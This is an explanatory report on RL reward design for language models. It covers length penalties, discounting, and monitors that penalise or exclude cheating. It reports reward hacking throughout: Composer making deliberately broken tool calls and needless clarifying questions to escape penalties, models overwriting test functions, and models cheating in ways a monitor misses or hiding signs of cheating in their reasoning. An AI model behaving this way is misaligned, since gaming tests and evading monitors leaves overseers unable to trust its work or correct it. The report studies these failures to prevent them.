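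They consider discounting better than a fixed penalty per token. Discounting multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every token, so a right answer after $K$ tokens earns $\gamma^K$ and a wrong one still earns 0. Suppose a policy uses 5,000 tokens per attempt and solves a problem 2% of the time. With $\gamma=0.99999$, an attempt earns about 0.019 on average. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, it earns −0.03 on average, so the policy would score higher by stopping at once.

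Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that discounting makes distant rewards less influential. With $\gamma=0.9999$, a right answer after 10,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.37, and with $\gamma=0.999$ it receives less than 0.0001. If a problem needs more reasoning than the discount allows for, the model may get almost no credit for solving it. They therefore recommend neither method and prefer to adjust a setting in PPO that controls how training spreads credit for the final score over earlier tokens.

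Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show why a mild discount need not reduce accuracy. If $p$ is the success rate and $\bar K$ the average length of a successful response, the average reward is approximately

$$J\approx p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(\bar K-1)\big]$$

When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the policy with the higher success rate scores higher, and length matters only between policies that succeed equally often. For example, a policy that is right 90% of the time with 1,000 tokens scores higher than one that is right 80% of the time with 200 tokens if $\gamma$ is above about 0.99985, and lower if $\gamma$ is below that.

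They also describe a small cost per token as equivalent to discounting. The two agree in the limit, since a small enough cost also puts accuracy first, but only the cost applies to failed responses. On a problem the policy never solves, every length earns the same under discounting, while any cost per token favors stopping immediately. Fatemi and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest on the hardest problems.

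In Ayoub and colleagues' experiments, discounting shortened responses with little effect on accuracy:

| Model and test | Accuracy without and with discount | Tokens without and with discount |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, school mathematics | 91.1%, 91.1% | 218, 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics | 80.9%, 81.1% | 125, 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8%, 64.6% | 491, 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5%, 24.8% | 328, 258 |

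Each figure averages three training runs, and the runs without a discount had the same length limit. The researchers chose discounts that had not reduced accuracy on the training problems, so the results show only that a suitable value exists. When they tried a range of discounts on another model, the stronger ones lowered accuracy.

Discounting can also cause collapse. Ayoub and colleagues warn that if a policy changes too quickly, it learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. They slow the change with a KL anchor to a recent copy of the model, which they replace at regular intervals. They also discount only the reasoning, because discounting the whole response lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point and sometimes led the model to leave out required format tags or drop zeros from long numbers.

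### Training that kept accuracy

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues about the source of the problem. They kept a simple penalty that gives any response over 4,000 tokens a score of 0, and changed the training algorithm. With ordinary GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. When they scaled the advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher, with responses of similar length.

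They then raised the clipping limit, because the old one often blocked updates that would have made words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, more likely. They also discarded groups in which every response scored 0 or every response scored 1. At the start of training, nearly half of the problems produced only zeros, mostly because the responses were too long. Later, about 40% produced only correct answers. Without the filter, the model settled at around 2,000 tokens, half of its allowance. With the filter, responses first became much shorter and then grew again to use more of the allowance.

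The final 7-billion-parameter model used 69% fewer tokens on average over five tests, and its accuracy rose slightly on all of them. On AIME 2024 it scored 55.6%, compared with 55.4% before training, while its average response shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. Liu and colleagues also tried three other length penalties with the same algorithm. These changed the balance between length and accuracy, but none was clearly better overall than the simple cutoff.

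Replacing GRPO's division is not the only solution, however. Li and colleagues kept it and changed the reward to

$$R'=\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\bar\ell$ the average length in the group. A wrong answer with a task reward of 0 stays at 0 however long it is. They also discarded groups in which every answer was right. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. Responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long in training, so a tight limit doesn't explain the saving.

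With the penalty strength $\alpha$ at 0.33, the model kept nearly all the gains from training, but at 1.0 it gained much less. When Li and colleagues instead subtracted a length penalty from the task reward, performance fell at every weight they tried. A similar subtractive formula from Kimi k1.5, an earlier reasoning model, caused training to collapse.

The successful methods had these conditions in common and in contrast:

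| Method | Does length change the score of a wrong answer? | Scaling of advantages | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Near the limit, by at most 0.1 | Over each small batch | Drops groups with equal scores |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Over the whole batch | Drops all-right and all-wrong groups |
| Li and colleagues | No | Within each group | Drops all-right groups |
| Ayoub and colleagues | No | Within each group | KL anchor to a recent copy |
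| Lee and colleagues, ACOER | No | Within each group | Lowers the bonus when accuracy falls |

In four of the five methods, a model gains nothing by shortening a failed answer. Magistral is the exception, but its penalty is small, applies only near the length limit, and keeps its relative size because scaling is not done separately for each problem. Magistral also shows that training can penalise long wrong answers without collapsing. The correct-only rewards that failed were used without filtering out groups in which every answer was right. Such filtering is therefore a plausible second safeguard, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

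Even a good method for shortening responses can reduce accuracy when applied to a stronger model. Liu and colleagues applied theirs, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, to an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Its responses became 55% shorter, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to public training problems that were too easy for the model. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled to 70%, to the original model. The combined model scored 66.7% and used 46% fewer tokens than the original.

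## Broken, copied and evasive outputs that avoid a penalty

Some models trained with penalties have produced broken commands, copies of their own instructions or needless questions. These outputs can be fallback responses, but they are harder to recognise as giving up than a refusal or a very short answer because they can look like malfunctions. Training reinforces higher-scoring responses, and whether the text makes sense to a reader matters only if it affects the score. If a broken response scores better on average than an honest attempt, training makes broken responses more common.

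### Broken tool calls in Composer

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on real use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it.

Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the software carries out. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never gave it a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and treating them as negative.

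Discarding examples with broken tool calls can hide the problem. Suppose that a completed request scores +1 and a failed one −1. Half of the requests are easy, and the model completes 90% of them, for an average score of +0.8. The other half are hard, and it completes 20%, for an average of −0.6. If the model breaks its tool call on every hard request and those examples are discarded, the average score of the remaining examples rises from +0.1 to +0.8, while the share of all requests that it completes falls from 55% to 45%.

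Discarding an example has the same effect on the weights as giving it an advantage of zero. If the baseline is an average over many different requests, attempts at a hard request mostly get negative advantages, which is worse than being discarded. If the baseline came only from other attempts at the same request, their advantages would average zero, and discarding would not directly favor broken calls. Cursor doesn't describe its baseline, but a broad one is plausible because a user's request normally gets one response.

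#### Discarding responses that run too long

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more controlled test of discarding. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and compared three ways to treat responses that reached the limit before giving an answer:

| Treatment of an overlong response | Share of overlong responses | Training accuracy |
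|---|---|---|
| Scores 0, like a wrong answer | Fell | Rose |
| Counts as 0 in the group's average, but causes no update itself | In between | Rose |
| Left out completely | Rose | Fell |

When the researchers left out overlong responses completely, accuracy rose among the responses that finished but fell overall, as in the invented case. They call this "a form of reward hacking". When the limit was about 32,000 tokens, few responses reached it and all three models were equally accurate, so leaving out the overlong responses had brought no lasting benefit.

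The middle option worked better because the overlong responses still lowered the group's average reward. Finished responses then had a positive advantage on average, so training somewhat reinforced finishing.

Excluding some carefully chosen overlong responses can help. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained coding models and found that the more overlong responses they excluded, the faster the model's outputs grew towards the length limit. When they excluded all of them, accuracy rose quickly and then dropped. Their method excludes only a random share of the overlong responses that don't end in repeated text. It was more stable and reached a higher final accuracy. Without the repetition condition, a model could escape a bad score by repeating itself until it reached the limit. Cursor excluded none, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, because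 it saw no benefit from exclusion in small tests.

#### How harshly to penalise a broken call

Malformed calls can also spread if training keeps them but penalises them too weakly. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a language model grading an agent's work on the Claw-Anything tasks gave high scores to some attempts that contained malformed calls. Training collapsed by step 97. The researchers returned to step 70 and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each format error, with a minimum reward of 0. Training collapsed again at step 187. They then returned to step 170 and ended each attempt at its first malformed call, with a reward of 0. Training stayed stable through step 270, where the reported run ends.

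Rewards couldn't fall below 0, which limited the effect of the 0.1 penalty for each error. An attempt worth 0.8 still earned 0.5 after three errors, and one that was already going to earn 0 lost nothing. Under the stricter rule, both would earn 0. Doing nothing would presumably earn 0 too, so the stricter rule didn't make giving up more attractive than trying. But there is limited evidence that it solved the problem, because training with it ran for only 100 steps, and training with the weaker penalty ran for 117 before it collapsed.

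*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports a similar repair for a 4-billion-parameter research agent. Originally, the program returned an error message after a malformed call and let the model continue. After about 40 training steps, the model often made so many malformed calls that training crashed. The researchers then changed the program to end an attempt at the first malformed call and count that attempt as a format violation.

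Some agents stop producing any content. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) classes an output as collapsed if it contains only the end-of-turn marker, and interprets this as a way to maximise reward or avoid penalties. The outputs of Verma's software-repair model shrank to four tokens even though there was no penalty to avoid, so this interpretation needs evidence from the reward in each case.

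### Questions that postpone risky edits

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score, but it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Asking was therefore the better choice when an edit was likely enough to be bad, just as abstaining is when wrong answers are penalized.

Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward function, asking never earned less than editing, however many questions the model asked. The model's editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but doesn't give the new formula.

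Questions that only postpone the work are harder to correct than broken tool calls, because some questions are necessary and a broken call is never the right response. A penalty on every question would push the model towards editing code before it understood the request, so the reward has to distinguish necessary questions from evasive ones.

Cursor does not report how often either behaviour occurred, and it did not run a controlled comparison like the one in the Skywork report. Its explanations are still credible because the incentives it describes would favor these behaviours and it had access to the reward functions.

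Other odd habits in Composer have less certain causes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions that the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. Cursor sometimes adds rewards to correct such habits. The length penalty counts both thinking tokens and the tokens in tool calls, where the model writes its code. Reasoning in comments might have been a way to reduce the penalty, but only if it gave less weight to tokens in tool calls.

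### Copied text under stacked penalties

*RLNVR* describes a model that copied familiar text. Rohit Krishnan and Jon Evans trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. A post received a higher reward if it resembled earlier posts that had done well on Bluesky, a social network. Rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8.

In Krishnan and Evans's first run, the posts varied for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight responses to each prompt were identical and contained little more than the article's title and a link. Identical responses produce no update, which explains why the model kept giving them. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model had learned to treat them as safe for this reason, but that is unlikely to be why the responses became identical, since training doesn't reward a lack of updates.

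They added a penalty for responses that were too similar to each other. The model then began repeating phrases within a single post, so they added penalties for that too. The paper lists these deductions:

| Reason for the penalty | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| Copying the prompt | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Responses too similar to each other | 0.10 |
| Repeated phrases | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Suspicious patterns | 0.20 |
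| Empty response | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **0.85 to 1.00** |

With several penalties active, the model began copying its prompts, then the instructions that came with every prompt, and then other familiar text. Krishnan and Evans conclude that copying was safer because original posts risked several penalties at once. Since copying also had a penalty, it could score better only if the check missed some copies or if original posts lost more to penalties.

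The paper gives 0.85 as the maximum total of the original penalties, but also reports that the repair reduced that maximum from 2.8 to 0.85. The listed values are probably the reduced ones, because the paper gives nearly the same values for its later training settings. A reduction from 2.8 to 0.85 is also a cut of 70%, which fits the paper's statement that Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

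Krishnan and Evans recommend capping the total penalty at 50% of the typical positive reward. For a reward of 0.8, the cap would be 0.4, which even the repaired system exceeded. The cap is one project's rule of thumb, based on preliminary work with a very small model. They also rewrote the standing instructions to stop the model from copying them, so the smaller penalties may not explain all of the improvement.

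How often ordinary posts trigger a penalty matters as much as its size, so the maximum penalty is also a poor guide to what training will favor. In a small test on six prompts, 28% of the model's responses had significant repetition before training, so the model could not easily avoid a repetition penalty by writing as it normally did.

### Three penalties for long lists of emotions

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties of different strengths on one task. The model lists words for the emotions a person shows in a video clip. The score measures how well the list matches words that human annotators chose, and it treats synonyms as one word. Extra synonyms therefore don't lower the score, while extra guesses might produce a match, so the model learned to write long lists.

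The researchers multiplied the score by a factor that falls below 1 when the model's list is longer than the human one. If the human list has $m$ words and the model's has $n$, the three factors are

$$P_1=\frac{1}{n-m+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{m}{n},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

The table shows the factors for a clip with four human labels, and the test scores of the trained models:

| Penalty | Factor for 5 words | Factor for 8 words | Test score |
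|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 67.60 |
| $P_2$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $P_3$ | 0.86 | 0.67 | 68.05 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.39 |

All three penalties prevented overlong lists. Lian and colleagues report that the strictest one, $P_1$, also caused "reward degradation", and they recommend the other two. But the model's average test score over three runs was only slightly lower with $P_1$ (67.74) than with $P_2$ (68.05) or $P_3$ (68.00). Some of the lower reward may reflect stricter scoring, since $P_1$ halves the score of a list with one extra word.

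This is therefore weak evidence that a strict penalty damages a model, but it shows a safer way to apply one. Because the penalty multiplies the score, it can reduce the reward for a partly correct list, but not below zero. An empty list earns nothing, so the model has no reason to stop answering. It can avoid the penalty completely by listing fewer words.

The formulas don't always rank from strict to mild in the order that Lian and colleagues give. If a clip has only one human label, $\log m$ is 0, so $P_3$, supposedly the mildest factor, reduces the score of any longer list to 0, while $P_1$ would still leave a two-word list with half its score.

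### A penalty on garbled text that prevented collapse

In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) used a much larger penalty and found that it kept training stable. They trained reasoning models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A response scored −1 instead if it was repetitive or too long, or if it contained garbled characters or mixed languages. This penalty is as large as the reward for a right answer and twice the maximum under Krishnan and Evans's rule.

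For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Hou and colleagues report these results on MATH-500:

| Training step | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | Overlong with penalty | Overlong without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 78.6% | 79.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 80.1% | 79.2% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 120 | 81.2% | 76.4% | 1.6% | 16.3% |

At step 160, the model trained with the penalties still scored 81.2%, and only 0.7% of its responses were too long. Without the penalties, response length grew extremely fast after about 100 steps. The comparison tested all the penalties together, so we can't tell from it how much the penalty on garbled text contributed.

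The model could avoid the penalty by writing readable text of a reasonable length, even if its answer was wrong. On a problem it solved 10% of the time, such an attempt averaged 0.1 points. A refusal would presumably score 0, like any other wrong answer, so attempting the problem was better at any success rate above zero.

A penalty like this works only if some of the sampled responses are readable. Hou and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem and compared each score with the average of the other 63. If 63 responses are garbled and one is readable but wrong, the readable one gets an advantage of +1. But if all 64 are garbled, every advantage is zero and the penalty has no effect. When the researchers sampled responses with less randomness, training often collapsed within a few steps. They suggest that the model could no longer produce a coherent response to reinforce.

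### When an ordinary attempt can avoid the penalty

The break-even condition depends on the average penalty for an ordinary attempt and on the score of the fallback response, so the size of the penalty is not the main difference between these cases. Even a small penalty can make the fallback score higher than an ordinary attempt if ordinary attempts trigger it often and the fallback doesn't. A large penalty does little harm if ordinary attempts rarely trigger it.

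| Training | Could an ordinary attempt avoid the penalty? | What the fallback response earned |
|---|---|---|
| Composer, broken calls | Not on tasks it was likely to fail | No negative reward, because Cursor discarded it |
| Composer, questions | Not if the edit was risky | No penalty for unwritten code |
| *RLNVR* | Probably not reliably | Apparently more than original writing |
| Lian and colleagues | Yes, with a shorter list | 0 for an empty list |
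| Hou and colleagues | Yes, with readable text | Presumably 0, like a wrong answer |

Li and Shi's theorem-proving experiment also fits this pattern, because a model can hardly avoid errors while it is learning to write proofs.

Whether an attempt can avoid a penalty also depends on the model's current ability. Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls, and the first malformed call ends the attempt with a score of −1. An attempt with no malformed calls has a 50% chance of succeeding and earning 1; otherwise it earns 0, as does doing nothing. A model that writes 99% of its calls correctly makes no malformed calls in 82% of attempts and averages +0.23 points. A model that writes 90% correctly does so in only 12% of attempts and averages −0.82, so the same penalty would teach it to do nothing. If a malformed call scored 0 instead, as in *Maco-RL*, both models would earn more on average by attempting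 the task than by doing nothing.

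## Penalties for cheating, compared with filtering and other alternatives

When a monitor penalizes honest attempts by mistake, refusing a hard problem can score better than attempting it honestly. A smaller penalty reduces that risk, but monitors also miss some cheating, so if the penalty is too small, cheating still earns more reward on average than honest attempts do.

### How large the penalty has to be

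Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and a cheat always passes them. A monitor catches a fraction $d$ of cheats and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of honest attempts, and every flag costs $P$ points. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it averages $p-fP$ points, cheating averages $1-dP$, and declining earns 0. Honest work scores best only if

$$\frac{1-p}{d-f}<P<\frac{p}{f}$$

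Below this range cheating scores more than honest work, and above it declining does. The table shows the average scores when the monitor catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts:

| Penalty | Cheating | Honest, solves 60% | Honest, solves 10% | Honest, solves 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.55 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.20 | +0.53 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −2.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

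On the problem that the policy solves 60% of the time, any penalty between 0.53 and 12 makes honest work better than both cheating and declining. At a 10% solve rate, the range narrows to between 1.2 and 2. At 5%, the penalty would have to be above 1.27 to make honest work better than cheating and below 1 to make it better than declining, so no penalty works. The same is true whenever the solve rate $p$ is below $f/d$, which is 6.25% for this monitor.

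Changing how a flag affects the reward can help when changing the size of a fixed penalty can't. If a flag cancels the reward instead of subtracting a fixed amount, a wrongly flagged attempt that had already failed loses nothing. Honest attempts then average $0.95p$, which is never worse than declining. But cheating still averages 0.2, so it scores more than an honest attempt on any problem with a success rate below 21%. Adding a penalty of 0.3 to each flag would lower the average for cheating to −0.04, and honest attempts would score best at any success rate above about 1.6%. With a fixed penalty that gave cheating the same average, honest attempts would score best only at success rates above 6.5%.

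### Penalising flagged attempts or excluding them

Developers can also leave flagged attempts out of training. A December 2025 benchmark compared this with penalties, using Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. The environment had a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. When the researchers did nothing to prevent cheating, the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems.

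A correct solution earned 3 points, and a properly formatted response earned another 0.5. The penalty for a flag was 3 points. The researchers tried four kinds of monitor, with three training runs for each combination:

- A perfect monitor checked each solution against the real tests.
- An artificially weakened version had some of its verdicts flipped, so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time.
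- A probe, which is a small classifier, looked for signs of cheating in the model's internal activity.
- Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the code and judged it.

With the perfect monitor, cheating fell to about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under exclusion. In both cases the models coded better than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Exclusion was slightly less effective because it doesn't discourage related habits. For example, some responses solved the problem but also tried to replace the test function, and training kept rewarding them because the monitor didn't count them as cheating.

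With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented cheating more reliably than exclusion. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with exclusion and one with a penalty. But exclusion harmed coding less, leaving performance about 2.3 percentage points higher at the same monitor accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Under both methods, coding was worse with less accurate monitors. The researchers suggest that penalizing an honest solution discourages the sound code in it, while wrongly excluding honest solutions leaves the model fewer examples to learn from.

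This damage was weaker coding performance, and the benchmark doesn't report that any model gave up. The weakened monitor probably wouldn't make models give up, because its mistakes were random. It would presumably have flagged refusals as often as honest solutions, so a model couldn't have avoided false alarms by refusing. A monitor that raises false alarms only about code would better test whether false alarms make models give up.

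#### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A monitor's overall accuracy did not predict how much the models cheated. With a penalty based on the probe, which was right 80% of the time during training, none of the three runs learned to cheat. With the monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs learned to cheat, and cheating averaged 15%. The language model judge was right only about half the time during training but caught roughly 85% to 95% of cheats. Penalties based on the judge still protected against cheating but greatly reduced coding performance. When the judge was used for exclusion instead, two of the three runs learned to cheat.

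The failed run with the 90% monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. A caught cheat still earned 0.5 points for its format, and a missed one earned 3.5, so cheating averaged 0.8. A wrong answer earned 0.5 unless the monitor flagged it, so training rewarded cheating more than honest failure. If the monitor also flagged 10% of honest attempts, an attempt with a 20% chance of success also averaged 0.8 (0.5 for format, plus 0.6 for correct answers, minus 0.3 for false flags). The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start, so on the harder ones cheating earned at least as much as honest work.

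The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1. They warn that it would probably also damage coding more, because solutions wrongly flagged as cheating would lose more reward.

Excluding flagged attempts from training can leave too few to learn from. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of the attempts, so the cheats it missed had a large influence on each update, and cheating spread within a few steps. Exclusion can also give the model a fallback, as it did with Composer's broken tool calls.

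### A penalty that never takes the score below zero

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested a milder penalty. Their task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a list of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. A separate check, which plays no part in ordinary training, shows whether the arithmetic is really correct. With a penalty of $P$, the reward is

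$$R=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the test passes and the arithmetic is correct}\\1-P&\text{if the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong}\\0&\text{if the test fails}\end{cases}$$

The tested values of $P$ were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Even at the largest value, cheating earned 0.25, more than an honest failure, while declining earned 0 and could never score better than trying. False alarms weren't a problem either, because every cheat in this environment changes material that the model should have left alone, which a comparison with the original files reveals.

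Khalifa and colleagues applied the penalty to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that, without it, cheated in more than 96% of its final test responses. Cheating fell below 20% at all three penalty sizes, and fell further with larger penalties, while the model kept improving at the real task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems it was not trained on, the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

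This success probably depended on how often the model could solve the problems. Honest work scores better than cheating only if the model's success rate is above 75% when $P$ is 0.25, or above 25% when $P$ is 0.75. The same model reached about 78% when it learned without cheating, so honest work could eventually score better even at the smallest penalty. On much harder problems, cheating would still score better under a penalty of this kind. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards would make this worse, because it cancels the size of the penalty in any group with some cheats and no correct answers.

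#### Instructions that damaged the task

Khalifa and colleagues also tried warning the model in the prompt instead of penalizing it. One version asked the model not to change the test, and a stricter one added that any such attempt would invalidate its solution. Cheating fell faster than with the penalties, but so did real performance, which settled at about 40% correct with the milder warning and fell to zero with the stricter one.

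The warnings didn't change any scores, so a penalty larger than the task reward can't explain this collapse. Khalifa and colleagues don't say what the model wrote instead, so it may have given up or failed in some other way. A developer who measured only the cheating rate would have preferred the warnings, because a model that produces nothing useful doesn't cheat.

They had more success with inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request afterwards. The model cheated nearly all the time while the request was in its prompt and almost never after it was removed. But its performance on the real task dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

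### Filtering the examples before reinforcement learning

The highest success rate in *Countdown-Code* came from filtering the model's training data before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had first trained the model to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of them passed the test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating. When the researchers removed those and repeated the same reinforcement learning without a penalty, cheating stayed near zero and the success rate reached 78%.

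Unlike excluding flagged rollouts, removing these examples means the model never learns to imitate the cheats, so it rarely produces one for reinforcement learning to reward. The filter requires an exact check of the answers, but only once, on a fixed set of examples, whereas a penalty requires a working detector throughout training.

Filtering in advance can't help if the model discovers a cheat by itself. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without the o4-mini examples did so, as did Qwen3-4B in every run of the December benchmark that had the loophole and no countermeasure. *Countdown-Code* compares countermeasures on only one model and one short task.

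### Cheating that the monitor never detects

The worked example assumed that the monitor catches every kind of cheating equally often. If it always misses one kind, $d$ is 0 for that kind, which then earns the full point however large the penalty is. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this case with Qwen3-8B on the same arithmetic game, using a monitor that recognised only one of three kinds of cheating. With a penalty, that kind disappeared, so the monitor would have reported no cheating, but the model cheated in another way on about 26% of its attempts. The result was similar at every penalty size they tried.

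The penalised models also cheated more on a different task, programming problems with a loophole, where their cheating rate rose from 11.5% before the training to about 39% after it. Khalifa and colleagues got different results on other tasks, probably because their penalty covered every kind of cheating in the game.

Penalties on a model's written reasoning can similarly reduce the visible signs of cheating without reducing the cheating itself, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

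#### Confining what the model learns from cheating

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which uses the monitor without changing the reward. They leave the original model's weights fixed and add two small sets of parameters, one to keep and one to remove after training. Both sets are active when the model attempts a task. If the monitor flags the attempt, only the removable set is updated, with twice the usual strength. Otherwise, both sets are updated. During training, they also give the model some tasks that have no loophole, with the removable set switched off, so that the final model works without it. After training, they delete the removable set, which ideally removes the cheating too.

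The model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the game without a loophole, it solved 79.2% of the problems, up from 60.2%. When the researchers ignored the monitor and let every attempt update both sets of parameters, the final model solved about as many problems but still cheated about 22% of the time. The low cheating rate therefore depended on directing the updates as well as deleting parameters. The GRAFT figures are averages over eight training runs, and those for the other methods are averages over three.

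One explanation is that training put little pressure on the model to find other kinds of cheating while the detected kind still earned the full reward. A penalty removes that reward, which makes the undetected kinds more rewarding by comparison.

Under GRAFT, a flag doesn't lower the score, so a false alarm should not make declining more attractive than trying. It would only put what the model learned from an honest attempt into parameters that the developer later deletes. The experiments didn't test this advantage, because in the arithmetic game the monitor missed cheats but never flagged honest work.

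#### Where a penalty works better

Leaving the reward unchanged also has a drawback. In one version of a small sorting task, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, even where cheating earned nothing, and stopped producing honest attempts that training could reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worth more relative to the cheats the monitor caught. Ward and colleagues report that GRAFT often performed worse than a penalty on the intended task, and recommend weighing that loss against the risk of undetected cheating.

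A developer can also combine the two. In six simple tasks with a model of only 135 million parameters, Ward and colleagues used extra practice on the same task, in which a flag subtracted 2 points, in place of the tasks without a loophole. Without any such practice, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six.

The reinforcement learning experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and tasks that the model completes in a single response. The monitors followed simple, fixed rules with gaps that the researchers had chosen, whereas a developer might use a language model as the judge. Ward and colleagues also picked tasks where penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in ordinary training. In a variant of the arithmetic game where only half of the prompts had a loophole, inoculation prompting worked as well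 as GRAFT.

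## Reward designs that keep hard tasks worth attempting

A developer can add a potential-based shaping term to any reward without changing which policy scores best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described the form of this term. If attempting a hard task is the best policy before the term is added, it remains the best policy afterwards.

### Potential-based shaping

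The developer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for every state $s$ of the task. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extras add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the potential after the end is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so this term changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of extra reward guarantees this.

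The earlier example shows how this differs from an ordinary penalty. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 in 20 steps or leave through a free exit in 2. The step penalty below is 0.08, and there is no discount. The potential is −0.08 times the distance to the goal, so it starts at −1.6. It becomes 0 when the episode ends, whether at the goal or the exit.

| Route | Task reward | With step penalty | With potential-based term |
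|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in 20 steps | 1 | −0.60 | 2.60 |
| Free exit in 2 steps | 0 | −0.16 | 1.60 |
| Goal after wandering for 200 steps | 1 | −15.00 | 2.60 |

The step penalty makes quitting the best choice. The potential-based term rewards each step towards the goal, but it adds a total of 1.6 to every route, so reaching the goal still scores 1 point more than quitting.

A bonus can also stop an agent from finishing the task. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at a goal to its right. If every move to the right earns 3 extra points, a move right and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent scores best by riding back and forth for ever. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, each move back loses an extra 3 points, and a round trip costs 2 points,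 as it did without the bonus. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

#### Why it cannot replace a penalty

A potential-based term cannot change how responses rank, so it cannot do what a developer who penalises length wants, which is to make a short right answer score more than a long right answer that scored the same before. Suppose the potential is −0.001 times the number of tokens written so far. The policy loses 0.001 points for each token, but when the response ends, the potential returns to 0 and the policy gets all of those points back. The same happens with a potential that tracks safety violations.

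A potential-based term would have no effect in most of the training described so far. If the algorithm gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on the total score, the term adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every response to a prompt, so subtracting the group's average removes it.

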